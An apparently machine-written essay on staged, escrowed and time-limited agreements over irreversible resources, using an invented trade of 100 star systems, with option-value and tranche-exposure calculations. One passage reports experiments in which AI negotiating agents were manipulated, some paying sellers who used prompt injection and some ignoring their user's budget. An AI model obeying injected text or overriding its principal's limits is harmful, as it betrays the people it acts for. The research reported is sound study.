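# Staged, escrowed and renegotiable agreements over resources that cannot be returned

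## Settlements between rival values, and the delegates who negotiate them

A value settlement is an agreement by which groups with different moral aims divide resources or accept limits on how they use them. Two parties in a parliament make a small one when they trade votes on the bills each cares about most, and a later vote can usually undo it. Writers on the long-term future have begun to consider much larger agreements, for example over who settles other star systems, and they expect groups to leave much of the bargaining to AI systems. A group whose negotiator got such terms wrong might give away something it could never get back.

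Economists, diplomats, lawyers and cryptographers have devised ways to limit losses of this kind, mainly to protect against a partner who breaks the agreement. The parties can split the exchange into steps, place the asset with a third party, set an end date for the agreement, or allow for renegotiation. It is not obvious how much these methods help when both sides keep to an agreement with bad terms.

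### Why rivals trade

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities for the world's poor, thinks animals don't matter morally, and eats meat mostly for convenience. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Neither changes the other's mind, but Paul's change of diet brings the poor several hundred dollars a year, Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and each considers the sacrifice small.

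People who disagree outright can do this too. Ord imagines two colleagues about to give $1,000 each to opposing sides of a fight over gun control. They would both rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, so they send it there.

Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives a numerical example in which two sides can either compromise or fight for total control. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most habitats. If they fight, each side has an even chance of winning everything. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the fight has an expected value of 50 for each. Suppose instead that the welfarists remove 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and keep some of every species. Each side might then get a value of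 about 60 for certain. Both gain because each cares more about its first few demands than about its last few.

A similar calculation appears in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals that groups might strike before AI transforms the economy. Two great powers have even odds of winning a contest that leaves the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If each values resources logarithmically, so that every tenfold increase counts the same, the contest is worth ½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100, the same as a certain 100 units. An even split gives each of them 5,000, so both prefer to split. That preference depends almost entirely on the logarithmic valuation, since powers that valued every unit equally would put the contest at 5,000.5 and very slightly prefer to fight.

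The gains from a settlement depend on what the parties want. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill describe a division in which people with common-sense ideals get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, get all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups come close to the best future they can imagine. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such bargains work between groups that value each extra unit of resources as much as the last and have very particular uses for it, because one group's gain is then mostly the other's loss. They also worry about threats, since a group can offer to refrain from something its rival hates and demand concessions in return. Nothing in the theory makes the division fair either, and Tomasik expects shares to follow each side's chance of winning the fight.

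### Principals and delegates

Ord points out that moral trade is only sure to make the outcome better by the traders' own values. Victoria and Paul judge the deal themselves and live with the result. A nation or a religious movement is a principal, the group whose interests are at stake, and it has to send a delegate, the person or AI system that negotiates for it. Because the delegate judges the deal, the fact that both sides signed is weaker evidence that both principals gain.

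Forethought expects delegates to make trade easier. Enormous numbers of superintelligent delegates could search for arrangements that suit everybody, and "iron-clad contracts" could remove the need for the parties to trust each other. But an iron-clad contract also binds the principal to whatever the delegate agreed to, which makes it dangerous when the terms are bad.

### A hundred star systems

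One invented case will serve from here on. Community A holds a recognised claim to 100 star systems that nobody has settled. Community B wants them. B also engages in a practice that A abhors; readers who want something definite can borrow from Tomasik, who imagines a company training its robots by a method that works extremely well and makes them suffer. A gives up its claim to the 100 systems, and B promises in return to abstain from the practice. B took up the practice for its own reasons, before anyone thought of a deal. (Otherwise the offer would be closer to extortion. Ord foresees people who start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop.)

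Once B has settled a system, A cannot get it back. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives a reason why this might be true. If a star system is far easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds it first can keep it indefinitely. Nobody knows whether defense is that much easier, but the example assumes it is. B's concession, by contrast, is a promise to refrain from the practice, which B must keep every year and can break whenever it likes.

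Victoria and Paul's arrangement has no such imbalance. Either can end it at any time, and they ask each other once a year how it is going, so neither can lose more than about a year's effort to a broken promise. If A and B's agreement collapses after B has settled everything, A loses 100 star systems and B loses some years of abstinence.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so the stakes in such a case would be high. The parties also could not easily put the bargain off. Tomasik thinks space is easiest to divide before the first self-replicating probes leave, which is also when the parties know least about what they are dividing.

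### Bad terms and broken terms

A's agreement can fail through defection, when a party does not do what it agreed to do. It can also fail because A's delegate accepted flawed terms. Terms are flawed if A would have rejected them on the information then available and the delegate accepted them because it erred or was manipulated.

In discussing when society should void an early deal, Forethought distinguishes a party that seriously misjudged the terms, given the information available to it, from one that merely regrets how things turned out. Anyone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money on a sensible contract. Similarly, if A builds a better telescope ten years after signing and finds that the systems were richer than anyone had reason to think, A has had bad luck, but the terms were not flawed. The terms would be flawed if the survey showing this was already in A's own archive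 on the day of signing and the delegate never opened it.

Flawed terms and defection can occur separately or together.

| | B keeps the terms | B breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Good terms** | A loses the systems and gets an abstention it values more. | B settles systems and resumes the practice. A has been cheated. |
| **Flawed terms** | B does everything it promised, and A is still worse off than with no deal. | A is worse off and does not get even the poor return it agreed to, but the breach may give it grounds to stop. |

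Suppose that A, fearing defection, releases ten systems a year, and only after inspectors have visited B. Every year the inspectors look for the practice and correctly report that they found none, so after ten years all 100 systems are gone. This works if the terms were good. But the inspectors checked only whether B had kept its promise, not whether the promise was worth having, so if the terms were flawed, A gave up another ten systems under a bad agreement after each clean report.

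Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust. Factual trust concerns whether the other party is doing what it said, and receipts, repeated dealings, legal penalties and money held in escrow support it. Counterfactual trust concerns whether the other party would have done the same thing without the deal. Victoria has to believe that Paul was not about to give up meat anyway, and Paul may not be sure. Ord thinks contract law cannot help with this, and that a long agreement makes the problem worse because it is harder to say what someone would otherwise have been doing many years on. If B was about to abandon the practice because of its cost, B will pass every inspection, and A will have given up 100 star systems without changing what B does.

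The bottom row of the table implies that when the terms are flawed, a breach by B may be the best thing that can happen to A, since it offers a way out while some of the systems remain. Stricter enforcement protects A when the terms are good but can make A's loss more complete when they are flawed.

### How a delegate comes to accept bad terms

The simplest way is honest error, as when A's delegate misreads a survey, gets a sum wrong or bargains badly. There is some evidence that current AI systems make such errors. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents built on large language models bargained over several items at once. They worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted but failed to use it, and the final agreements followed the opening offers much more closely than they followed how much each side valued the items. Requiring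 the agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual moves look shrewder but did not make the agreements more efficient. A delegate with this weakness, faced with an opening demand for 100 systems, might settle near 100 when B would have taken 40. In the simulated consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), some buyer agents made cruder errors, ignoring the budget their user had set and buying things the user could not afford. Stronger models also got better deals there, and a principal with the weaker delegate may not notice the difference.

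The counterparty may also cause the delegate's error deliberately. B's negotiator might hide that B is already phasing out the practice, or play on the delegate's fear of losing the deal. Experiments have given mixed results on how easily this works on AI delegates. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), AI buyers faced sellers who begged desperately or used insults and threats. Models not trained to bargain lost most of what they could have gained, and in one of the hostile settings even GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort ended near zero, while an agent trained to bargain kept a solid surplus. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. The stronger models mostly resisted, but some others sent all their payments to sellers who used prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions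 to the AI.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) is more reassuring, but only about ordinary persuasion. Its results suggest that an attacker gains little by rewording a request, and that which agent receives the request matters more. Its rules forbade the requesting agents to threaten, coerce or deceive, and B's negotiator would be under no such rule. All of these experiments involve small simulated deals, so they show which weaknesses exist but give little indication of how often they would appear in negotiations over something as large as A's claim.

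A delegate can also reason well and resist every trick, yet pursue the wrong goal because it has misunderstood what its principal values. Suppose A objects to the suffering the practice causes, but A's delegate thinks A objects to the practice itself and secures a watertight ban on it by name. B then switches to a variant that causes just as much suffering and complies fully with the ban. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of AI agents that must turn private goals into a joint plan by talking, lists keeping track of the user's preferences while negotiating under uncertainty as one of the basic requirements of a delegate.

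Representing a principal's moral aims may be harder than it sounds. Forethought points out that two people can both accept classical utilitarianism and still disagree about what wellbeing is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. A delegate that knows only that its principal is utilitarian does not know enough to trade away a star system on the principal's behalf, and the principal may not have worked out the answers either.

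These causes are worth separating because different checks catch them. A second delegate that redoes the sums will probably find an arithmetic error. But it may fall for the same manipulation if it talks to the same counterparty, and it will approve the same terms if it works from the same mistaken account of what A values.

### The devices in outline

No contract term can bring back a system that B has settled, so A can protect only the part of its claim that it still holds. Staging would divide the transfer into tranches of, say, ten systems, so that A could stop partway and keep the rest. Under escrow, a third party would hold title to the systems and release it only when agreed conditions were met. A sunset clause would end A's duty to hand over further systems on a set date unless both communities renewed it. A review clause would oblige or entitle them to re-examine the agreement at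 a set time while it stayed in force. Renegotiation would change the terms after signing, but only with B's consent, and B would have less reason to consent with each system it settled.

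## What makes a transfer irreversible, and what waiting is worth

A's transfer of a star system to B can be physically, legally or practically irreversible. It is physically irreversible if B has used the system up or put it out of anyone's reach, because then not even B can return it. It is legally irreversible if the law treats B as the owner and gives A no claim to get the system back. It is practically irreversible if B holds the system so firmly that A could not take it back, whatever the law says. In the legal and practical cases, B could still choose to return the system, though A would be unwise to count on that.

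### Physical loss

A transfer can become physically irreversible before B arrives. Suppose B launches a settlement probe at 99 percent of the speed of light towards a system 50 light years away. The probe takes about 50.5 years to get there and a radio message takes 50, so an order to turn back can reach the probe in time only if B sends it within six months of the launch. If the agreement counted the system as transferred on the day of settlement, A would seem to have half a century to find a mistake, but would have to find it within those six months. A check meant to protect a tranche therefore has to come before the launch.

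### Title, leases and force

In 1955 France, which then governed Chad, signed a treaty of friendship with Libya for a limited term. In *Case Concerning the Territorial Dispute (Libyan Arab Jamahiriya/Chad)* (1994), the International Court of Justice considered whether a boundary set by such a treaty was also temporary. According to a United Nations summary, the Court found by 16 votes to 1 that the treaty defined the boundary. It also held that a boundary continues to exist independently of the treaty that created it. Nobody knows what law would govern star systems, but under this precedent B could keep its new territory after its agreement with A expired.

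A lease protects A only if A, or someone acting for it, will be able to evict the tenant at the end, and if the tenant cannot use up the property before then. Suppose A leases the 100 systems to B for a century. The transfer is fully reversible in law, because A keeps title. But when the lease ends, B has had a hundred years to settle and fortify the systems, and if defense is much easier than attack, A owns systems that it cannot enter. If B has also dismantled the planets for building material, A would gain little by getting in.

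Practical irreversibility is also hard to pin down, because it depends on how much a party would lose by reversing the transfer. Suppose A could retake one system by fighting a war, but would lose three others in it. A would never fight that war, so for planning purposes the system is gone. If a new weapon cut A's losses to half a system, the same transfer would become reversible again. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects of an action would fade if left alone and how far people could undo them if they tried.

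### When money can make up the loss

A payment can sometimes undo the harm of a transfer without undoing the transfer. If B burns fuel that A lent it, B can buy A the same amount on the open market, leaving A no worse off. The transfer is then not irreversible in the sense that matters here, even though the original fuel is gone. The same may be true of B's own sacrifice. B cannot get back the years in which it abstained from the practice, but if abstaining only cost it profit, money can replace that profit.

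Star systems are harder to price. If A wanted them as places where nobody would suffer, it may be unable to buy a substitute at any price. Beltratti and colleagues (1998), writing about environmental assets in the collection *Sustainability*, point out that most of the benefits and costs of very long-run decisions fall on future generations, whose valuations are uncertain because they have not been born. A sum that satisfies A's negotiators today might look far too small to their descendants.

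Even where money would make up for the loss, someone must have a duty to pay it. Under the United Nations International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that commits a wrongful act must restore the earlier situation, unless that is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit. Where restoration is unavailable, compensation becomes more important. But these duties arise from a wrongful act, and B has not committed one if it has kept every term of a bad agreement. Under these articles, it would then owe A neither the systems nor their price. A would first have to get the agreement annulled.

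### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, asked how a planner should evaluate an irreversible choice when better information may arrive later. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Analysts commonly replaced each uncertain benefit with its average and approved a project if the total was positive. Henry showed that this method leads planners to approve irreversible projects too often, even if they do not mind risk.

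Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land and two periods. The planner can develop the land now or preserve it and decide again later, but development is permanent. By the second period the planner knows what each use is worth. Write K for the later value of keeping the land as it is and T for the later value of having developed it. The value of learning before deciding is then

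E[max(K, T)] − max(E[K], E[T]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term belongs to a planner who sees the facts and then picks the better use. The second belongs to a planner who picks one use on the averages and keeps to it. The difference is never negative, since a planner who has learned the facts can always make the choice the other would have made.

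Suppose transferring the systems would be worth 10 to A if the deal is good (probability 0.7) and −20 if it is bad (probability 0.3). Acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so under the ordinary rule A should make the transfer. If A can instead wait one period, learn whether the deal is good, and refuse a bad one, it gets 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 (a gain one period later counts for nine-tenths as much), waiting is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

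Economists measure this advantage in two ways. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that Arrow and Fisher's option value differs from the one Dixit and Pindyck use in investment theory, although Fisher thought the two were equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's measure, used in environmental economics, is the value of the information to a principal that has already decided to wait. If A waited and learned nothing, it would make the same transfer a period late, for 0.9, so the information is worth 6.3 − 0.9 = 5.4. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the value of the right to wait. By waiting, A gives up the 1 it could have had at once, so the right is worth 6.3 − 1 = 5.3, which A would lose by transferring immediately.

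*The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2023) gives a simple formula for how large the risk must be before A should wait. With these payoffs, it produces two thresholds. If A had to choose now or never, it should transfer as long as the chance of a bad deal was below one in three. If A can wait and learn whether the deal is bad, it should transfer at once only if that chance is below one in 21, or about 5 percent. Deals between the two thresholds are worth making on average but still worth postponing.

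Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says an irreversible investment should go ahead only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is expected to be worth. In A's case, waiting for a definite answer would be slightly better than acting without one if the wait were 18 periods, and slightly worse if it were 19. The discount factor is a crude stand-in for the real losses from delay, some of which are also irreversible. If B's practice causes suffering, nobody can undo another year of it. Heyes and Kapur add that postponed projects pile up, and an organisation that can carry out only a few at a time may never get back to a good one.

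### What A has to learn

According to Fisher, postponing a decision gains nothing unless the decision maker learns something. Heyes and Kapur note that most of the research following Arrow and Fisher assumes that the information arrives with time. That assumption is reasonable for a forest whose value scientists are still discovering, but much less so for flawed terms in an agreement, because A can wait ten years and learn nothing from the survey in its own archive if nobody reads it.

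Suppose the bad deals in the example are bad because their terms are flawed. A waits one period and orders a check that finds an existing flaw with probability d and never raises a false alarm. A transfers the systems if the check finds nothing. Waiting is now worth 0.9 × (7 − 6(1 − d)), or 0.9 + 5.4d. A perfect check gives the earlier figure of 6.3. Waiting is worth 2.52 when d is 0.3 and 1.17 when d is 0.05, which is only a little better than acting now. If the check can never find the flaw, waiting is worth 0.9, which is less than A would get by transferring at once.

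Any d above about 2 percent justifies a delay, but most of the 6.3 depends on a good check. If the manipulated delegate reviews its own work, d may be close to zero.

### Exposure

A can also begin the transfer and keep checking while it is under way. Exposure is the share of the resource irreversibly transferred before somebody discovers a flaw or a defection and stops the deal. If A divides the systems into N equal tranches and has transferred K of them when the deal stops, exposure is K/N.

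Suppose the terms are flawed, and that each check between tranches finds the flaw with probability d. The first tranche always goes. The second goes only if the first check misses the flaw, which has probability 1 − d, the third only if two checks miss it, and so on. Adding these probabilities and dividing by N gives

expected exposure = (1 − (1 − d)^N) / (Nd).

For ten tranches of ten systems each, the results are as follows.

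| Chance that each check finds the flaw (d) | Expected exposure | Chance that all 100 systems go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 91% |

The formula also applies to defection, but d may be very different. If the inspectors who visit B have a 30 percent chance each year of catching a breach and no chance of catching flawed terms, the expected exposure under the same ten-year schedule is 32 percent for defection that begins at the start and 100 percent for flawed terms.

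Smaller tranches help much only if each check remains as likely to find the flaw. With 100 tranches of one system each and a 5 percent chance of finding the flaw at every check, expected exposure drops from 80 percent to 20 percent, but this requires about ten times as much checking. If A instead keeps the ten-year schedule and splits each year's 5 percent chance across ten smaller checks, expected exposure is still 78 percent.

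The formula also assumes that each check has the same chance of finding the flaw, even after earlier checks have missed it, which is probably too optimistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the reviewers cannot see the flaw at all, and that otherwise each check has a 60 percent chance of finding it. The average chance at the first check is still 30 percent, but expected exposure over ten tranches rises from 32 percent to 58 percent, because repeating a check does not help when every reviewer makes the same error.

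### Deals that cannot wait

The case for waiting assumes that the deal will still be available later. Forethought argues that some deals will not be, because both sides gain from them only while the outcome is uncertain. A householder and an insurer can both benefit from a policy agreed before lightning strikes the house, but not from one agreed afterwards. Similarly, two powers can both gain by agreeing to share while neither knows which of them will dominate, but they lose that opportunity once they find out.

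The model is the contest described earlier, in which the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and each side values resources logarithmically. If the stronger side has probability p of winning, it would accept as little as 10^(4p) guaranteed units instead of the contest, and its rival would accept as little as 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives its minimum.

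| Odds | Least the stronger side accepts | Surplus, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1% | 98% |
| 90:10 | 40% | 60% |
| 95:5 | 63% | 37% |
| 99:1 | 91% | 9% |

Forethought proves that waiting never raises the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds, because a move towards certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards parity increases it. Suppose the odds are 80:20 and next year's news will move them to either 99:1 or 61:39, with equal probability. The surplus is 84 percent today, but next year it will be either 9 or 97 percent, an average of 53. If the two sides would split the surplus in the same proportions whenever they signed, the weaker side does better by signing early than by waiting for its luck to turn, and the stronger side has reason to hold out. The weaker side can then offer a larger share to get the agreement now.

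Both the surplus and the wish to share depend on the assumption of logarithmic utility. If utility is linear, so that both sides value every unit equally, the surplus is zero at any odds. With square-root utility, which implies a milder dislike of risk, the surplus would be 49 percent at even odds, 18 percent at 90:10 and 2 percent at 99:1. Groups with moral aims may well be close to the linear case, since someone who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible has nearly as much use for the last star system as for the first.

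Forethought describes another early deal that does work for such groups. Ava thinks resources would do 100 times as much good if a certain moral theory is true, and she gives the theory a 10 percent chance. Ben values resources the same whether or not it is true. Each expects to have 50 units either way. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory turns out true, and she promises him 6 of hers if it does not. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. Although neither is averse to risk, they have to sign before anyone finds out whether the theory is true.

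Bargaining can also fail if the powers disagree too much about the odds. If each is 95 percent sure that it will win, each demands at least 63 percent of the total, and no division satisfies both. An even split remains acceptable to both until each puts its own chances above about 92 percent. But smaller disagreements can still reverse the advice about timing, so that the powers would do better to learn more before they bargain. If each side puts its chances at 90 percent, the surplus is only 20 percent, and evidence that persuaded both that the odds were even would raise it to 98 percent.

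Finally, the winner has to honor the deal once it knows that it could have won. Forethought admits that a power confident of taking most of the resources would have a strong reason to defect, and that damage to its reputation would hardly deter it. Forethought proposes several safeguards, including growing in step so that neither side gains a decisive lead, AI systems built to enforce the terms even against their makers, a jointly built enforcement body, and agreements of limited length. It is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, though nobody has tested these methods at this scale. A failed agreement need not be a disaster if the parties can recover what they staked, but it would be one for A if B had already settled the systems.

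The bargain between A and B depends less on ignorance of who is stronger than the great powers' bargain does. A wants the abstention and B wants the systems whatever they learn about their relative strength, so the gain can survive a delay, unless B grows strong enough to take the systems without abstaining in return. Where an early deal is worth having, only the signature has to come early, and A could sign now and release the systems later, after checking the terms. This keeps the option value only if A can still withdraw. If nobody can void the agreement, A's delegate makes the irreversible choice on the day it signs, before any probe has left.

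*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) summarised the argument on a forum, where Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested leaving the terms open. The parties would agree early on general principles of exchange and trust wiser people to interpret them fairly later. That would give a delegate fewer details to get wrong, but A would depend heavily on the interpreters. A cruder safeguard, from Forethought's paper, is to limit how much anyone can commit early, for example to 10 percent of their eventual claim. A's delegate could then sign away at most 10 systems, even if no check ever found anything wrong, but A would also forgo most of the gain from a good deal.

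## Dividing an exchange into steps

Handing over 100 systems one at a time gives B a reason to keep abstaining, because after the first, 99 others still depend on what B does next. If A handed over all 100 at once, B would have nothing more to gain by abstaining. Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates the general point with two parties who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to let the other pay and keep its own money. If they pay in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment, and a party that stops paying loses the rest of the other's donation. Dividing a large promise makes it more credible because most of what each party wants still lies ahead, but this incentive disappears at the last instalment.

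### The last step

The problem is easiest to see if B also pays in systems. Suppose each community holds 100 systems, each worth 1 unit to its holder and 2 to the other community, perhaps because they lie closer to the other's home. Swapping all of them would double the value of each side's holdings. The communities agree that each will hand over ten systems a year for ten years. No court will enforce the agreement, but each side will stop for good if the other fails to deliver.

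In the tenth year A can keep its last ten systems without losing anything, because B has no later deliveries to withhold. B can do the same. In year nine, both can see that nothing will arrive in year ten whatever they do, so neither has a reason to deliver then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so no system ever changes hands. Dividing the exchange into a thousand smaller steps would not help, because there would still be a known last step. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, point out that contributions to a shared project unravel in the same way if the number of rounds is finite and completing the project brings no bonus.

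People do complete instalment deals in practice, so the argument must assume too much. It assumes that both sides know exactly when the exchange will end, and that neither cares about anything outside it.

### How large a step can be

The parties can avoid a last step by each handing over a fixed fraction s of what they still hold at each step, so that something always remains. Let a unit be worth b to the side that receives it and c to the side that gives it up, and let δ be the discount factor.

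Take a round in which each side still holds R units. If both deliver, each gains (b − c)sR. In the next round the stocks are smaller by the factor 1 − s, and the gain counts for δ times as much because it comes later. Adding up this round and all the later ones, continuing is worth

(b − c)sR / (1 − δ(1 − s)).

A side that withholds its own share gets bsR this round and nothing afterwards. Continuing is at least as good as long as

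s ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

The limit does not depend on R, so it is the same in every round. With b = 2, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, it is 44 percent. If each side hands over 40 percent of its remaining stock in each round, a side with 100 systems gains 87 units by continuing and 80 by cheating. At 50 percent it would gain 91 by continuing and 100 by cheating, so it would cheat. Steps of 40 percent also complete most of the exchange quickly. Each side hands over 40 systems, then 24, then about 14, and has handed over 92 percent of its stock after five rounds.

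The limit depends heavily on how much there is to gain from the trade. If a system were worth only 1.2 to the other side, the largest safe step would be 7 percent, and at 1.1 no step would be safe. A's delegate has to know both A's values and B's. If B values its systems more than the delegate believes, a step that looks safe may tempt B to cheat.

Star systems also have to be handed over whole. After nine rounds at 40 percent, each side would have about one system left to hand over or keep. This creates a last step again, and in principle the incentive to keep the system at that step removes the incentive to hand over systems at every earlier one.

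A fairly small stake outside the deal would prevent this. If either side would lose reputation worth one of its own systems by breaking its word, each can trust the other with a final tranche of one system. The tranche before that can be 1.9 systems, because a cheat would lose both its reputation and the gain from the final tranche. Working backwards in the same way gives earlier tranches of 3.5, 6.4, 11.7, 21.1 and 38.1 systems. These seven tranches cover 84 systems, and an eighth would cover the rest. So a reputation worth one system can support an exchange a hundred times as large, provided the steps shrink towards the end. It could not support ten equal tranches, because each side would gain more by keeping its last ten systems than it would lose in reputation. The parties could also give the final tranches to a third party to hold, or leave the end date to chance. A 10 percent chance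 in each round that the exchange will end for outside reasons affects these sums in the same way as a discount factor of 0.9.

### Concessions that nobody can take back

Lockwood and Thomas study two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. A player who has been cheated can only refuse to give more, whereas in an ordinary repeated game they could withdraw the cooperation they were already giving. The players therefore cannot move to full cooperation at once, because neither would have a further increase to withhold if the other cheated. If they cooperate at all, their cooperation keeps rising toward a limit it never reaches.

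When the gains are proportional to the amount exchanged, as in the swap of systems, the best path the players can sustain closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in every period, again 1 − c/(δb). The 44 percent is therefore both the largest safe step and the best one for parties that want to finish quickly. If δ is no greater than c/b, one half here, they cannot cooperate at all.

The result changes if the gains taper off smoothly as the players approach full cooperation. In Lockwood and Thomas's example, each player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, so they would do best if both chose a level of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best sustainable path starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then about 0.56, and continues towards 0.8 without passing it.

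A player who skips a small step saves the cost of that step but loses the other player's next one, so the next step must be large enough to deter skipping. It must be about the size of the last step, multiplied by the ratio of a step's cost to its benefit and divided by δ. In this example, that ratio equals the current level of cooperation. Near a level of 0.4, the next step need be only half as large as the last. At 0.8 it must be just as large, and above 0.8 the steps would have to keep growing, which would carry the players past the level that is best for them, so they stop short of it. They lose little by stopping, since each gets 0.48 a period at a level of 0.8 and would get 0.50 at full cooperation, and the loss shrinks as they become more patient.

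The same authors find that it helps if players can take back a small part of what they have given. This makes cheating more profitable, but it also makes punishing a cheat more profitable, and the second effect matters more.

The original bargain between A and B fits this model badly, because only A's concession is irreversible. Suppose B loses as much from each year of abstaining as it would gain from one star system. If nothing else is at stake, B will keep abstaining only as long as it can expect at least one more system for every further year, so A's 100 systems can secure at most 100 years of abstention. A cannot make the abstention permanent by dividing the transfer differently, because B's yearly losses would continue after A ran out of systems. A would need something it could keep supplying or withholding indefinitely, such as trade. The model also leaves out the possibility that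 each transfer makes B stronger, which is central to the political scientist James Fearon's work on concessions.

### Starting small with a stranger

The calculations so far assume that each side knows what the other wants. Two papers by Joel Watson drop that assumption. In both, the partners decide together how much to put at stake, and each then chooses whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows at the start whether the other is the kind of partner who will cooperate. In Watson (2002), *Starting Small and Commitment*, the most efficient equilibria generally begin with small stakes that grow over time, and untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly. Two trustworthy partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were about each other at first. In Watson (1999), *Starting small and renegotiation*, a strong condition on how the partners may renegotiate also selects an equilibrium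 that starts small, but trustworthy and untrustworthy partners take longer to tell apart. Charles Osgood's GRIT strategy also starts small, with one side making small concessions and enlarging them if the other side returns them.

Parties who doubt each other can still begin, because they can make the stakes as small as they like. Suppose A thinks there is a 1 percent chance that B is trustworthy, and a full deal with a trustworthy B would be worth 50 systems to A. With δ = 0.9, the chance of getting that deal next round is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.45 of a system. A test would be worth running if it put less than that at risk, so A could risk a shipment of goods or some shared survey data, but not a whole system.

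A partner may also be honest but unable to deliver. In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, Rauch and Watson (1999) consider buyers who place a trial order with a firm in a developing country to learn whether it could carry out a large project. Similarly, B's government might sincerely promise to end the practice and then fail to control its own companies. A trial year could show this before A had given up much.

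### The patient cheat

A test with small stakes shows little if the partner knows that larger stakes are coming. If A doubles its tranches, handing over 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 systems and then the remaining 37, B can keep its side of the deal for six rounds and then take the last 37 without giving anything in return. Furusawa and Kawakami (2006), in *Gradual Cooperation in the Existence of Outside Options*, describe this kind of waiting as part of Watson's mechanism, in which rising stakes give the less willing partner a reason to delay betrayal until it can gain more.

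A can remove the reason to wait by raising the stakes more slowly. A cheat that gains nothing from honest exchange, and whose profit from betrayal is proportional to the tranche, will wait another round only if the next tranche is more than 1/δ times the current one. With δ = 0.9, A can raise its tranches by about 11 percent a round without making it worthwhile to wait. If the first tranche is one system, the transfer would take 24 rounds, compared with seven if the tranches doubled, and the largest tranche would be about 10 systems, compared with 37. With δ = 0.99, the tranches can grow by only 1 percent a round, and the transfer takes 70 rounds. A civilisation that plans to settle other stars is probably patient, so this remedy could be very slow.

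Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, tested gradual trust on 684 students in 48 sessions at universities in Vienna and Konstanz. In each round a sender chose no trust or low, medium or high trust, and the receiver then returned the trust or cheated. Other students played an all-or-nothing version with only no trust and high trust. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another. The experimenters also shrank the receivers' later payoffs, which lowered the receivers' discount factor to 0.5. In every session one of the eight receivers was a computer that always returned trust.

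The baseline payoffs show when a selfish receiver should cheat. It gets 15 points a round if the sender gives no trust, and more if the sender does:

| Trust given | Receiver's points if it returns trust | Receiver's points if it cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 42 |
| Medium | 36 | 72 |
| High | 42 | 80 |

If the receiver cheats at low trust and gets no trust afterwards, it earns a discounted total of 57 points. If it returns low trust once and then cheats at medium trust, it earns 65.5. Once it has medium trust, cheating immediately is worth 87, while waiting one more round to cheat at high trust is worth 83.5. So the selfish receiver imitates an honest one at low trust and reveals itself by cheating at medium trust, before the sender has risked the largest amount.

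This works because the receivers are impatient. With these payoffs, a receiver with a discount factor between about 0.55 and 0.58 would pass the medium test and then cheat at high trust. A more patient receiver would do best never to cheat, because it would continue to receive 42 points a round at high trust. The range of discount factors that leads to delayed cheating is narrow here only because the relationship has no fixed end. The transfer of a stock of 100 systems ends with the last tranche, after which B has nothing further to gain from A's trust.

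The students behaved broadly as the theory predicts. Depending on the version of the game, 54 to 69 percent of senders opened with low trust. In the first round of the baseline game, human receivers reciprocated low trust 59 percent of the time, medium trust 29 percent of the time and high trust 24 percent of the time.

But gradual trust did not always improve the outcome. The next table gives the joint gain as a share of what full cooperation would have produced, excluding each session's first ten matches. It also shows how many of the human receivers would have to be honest before a sender should risk high trust right away.

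| Version of the game | Honest receivers needed | Joint gain, gradual | Joint gain, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
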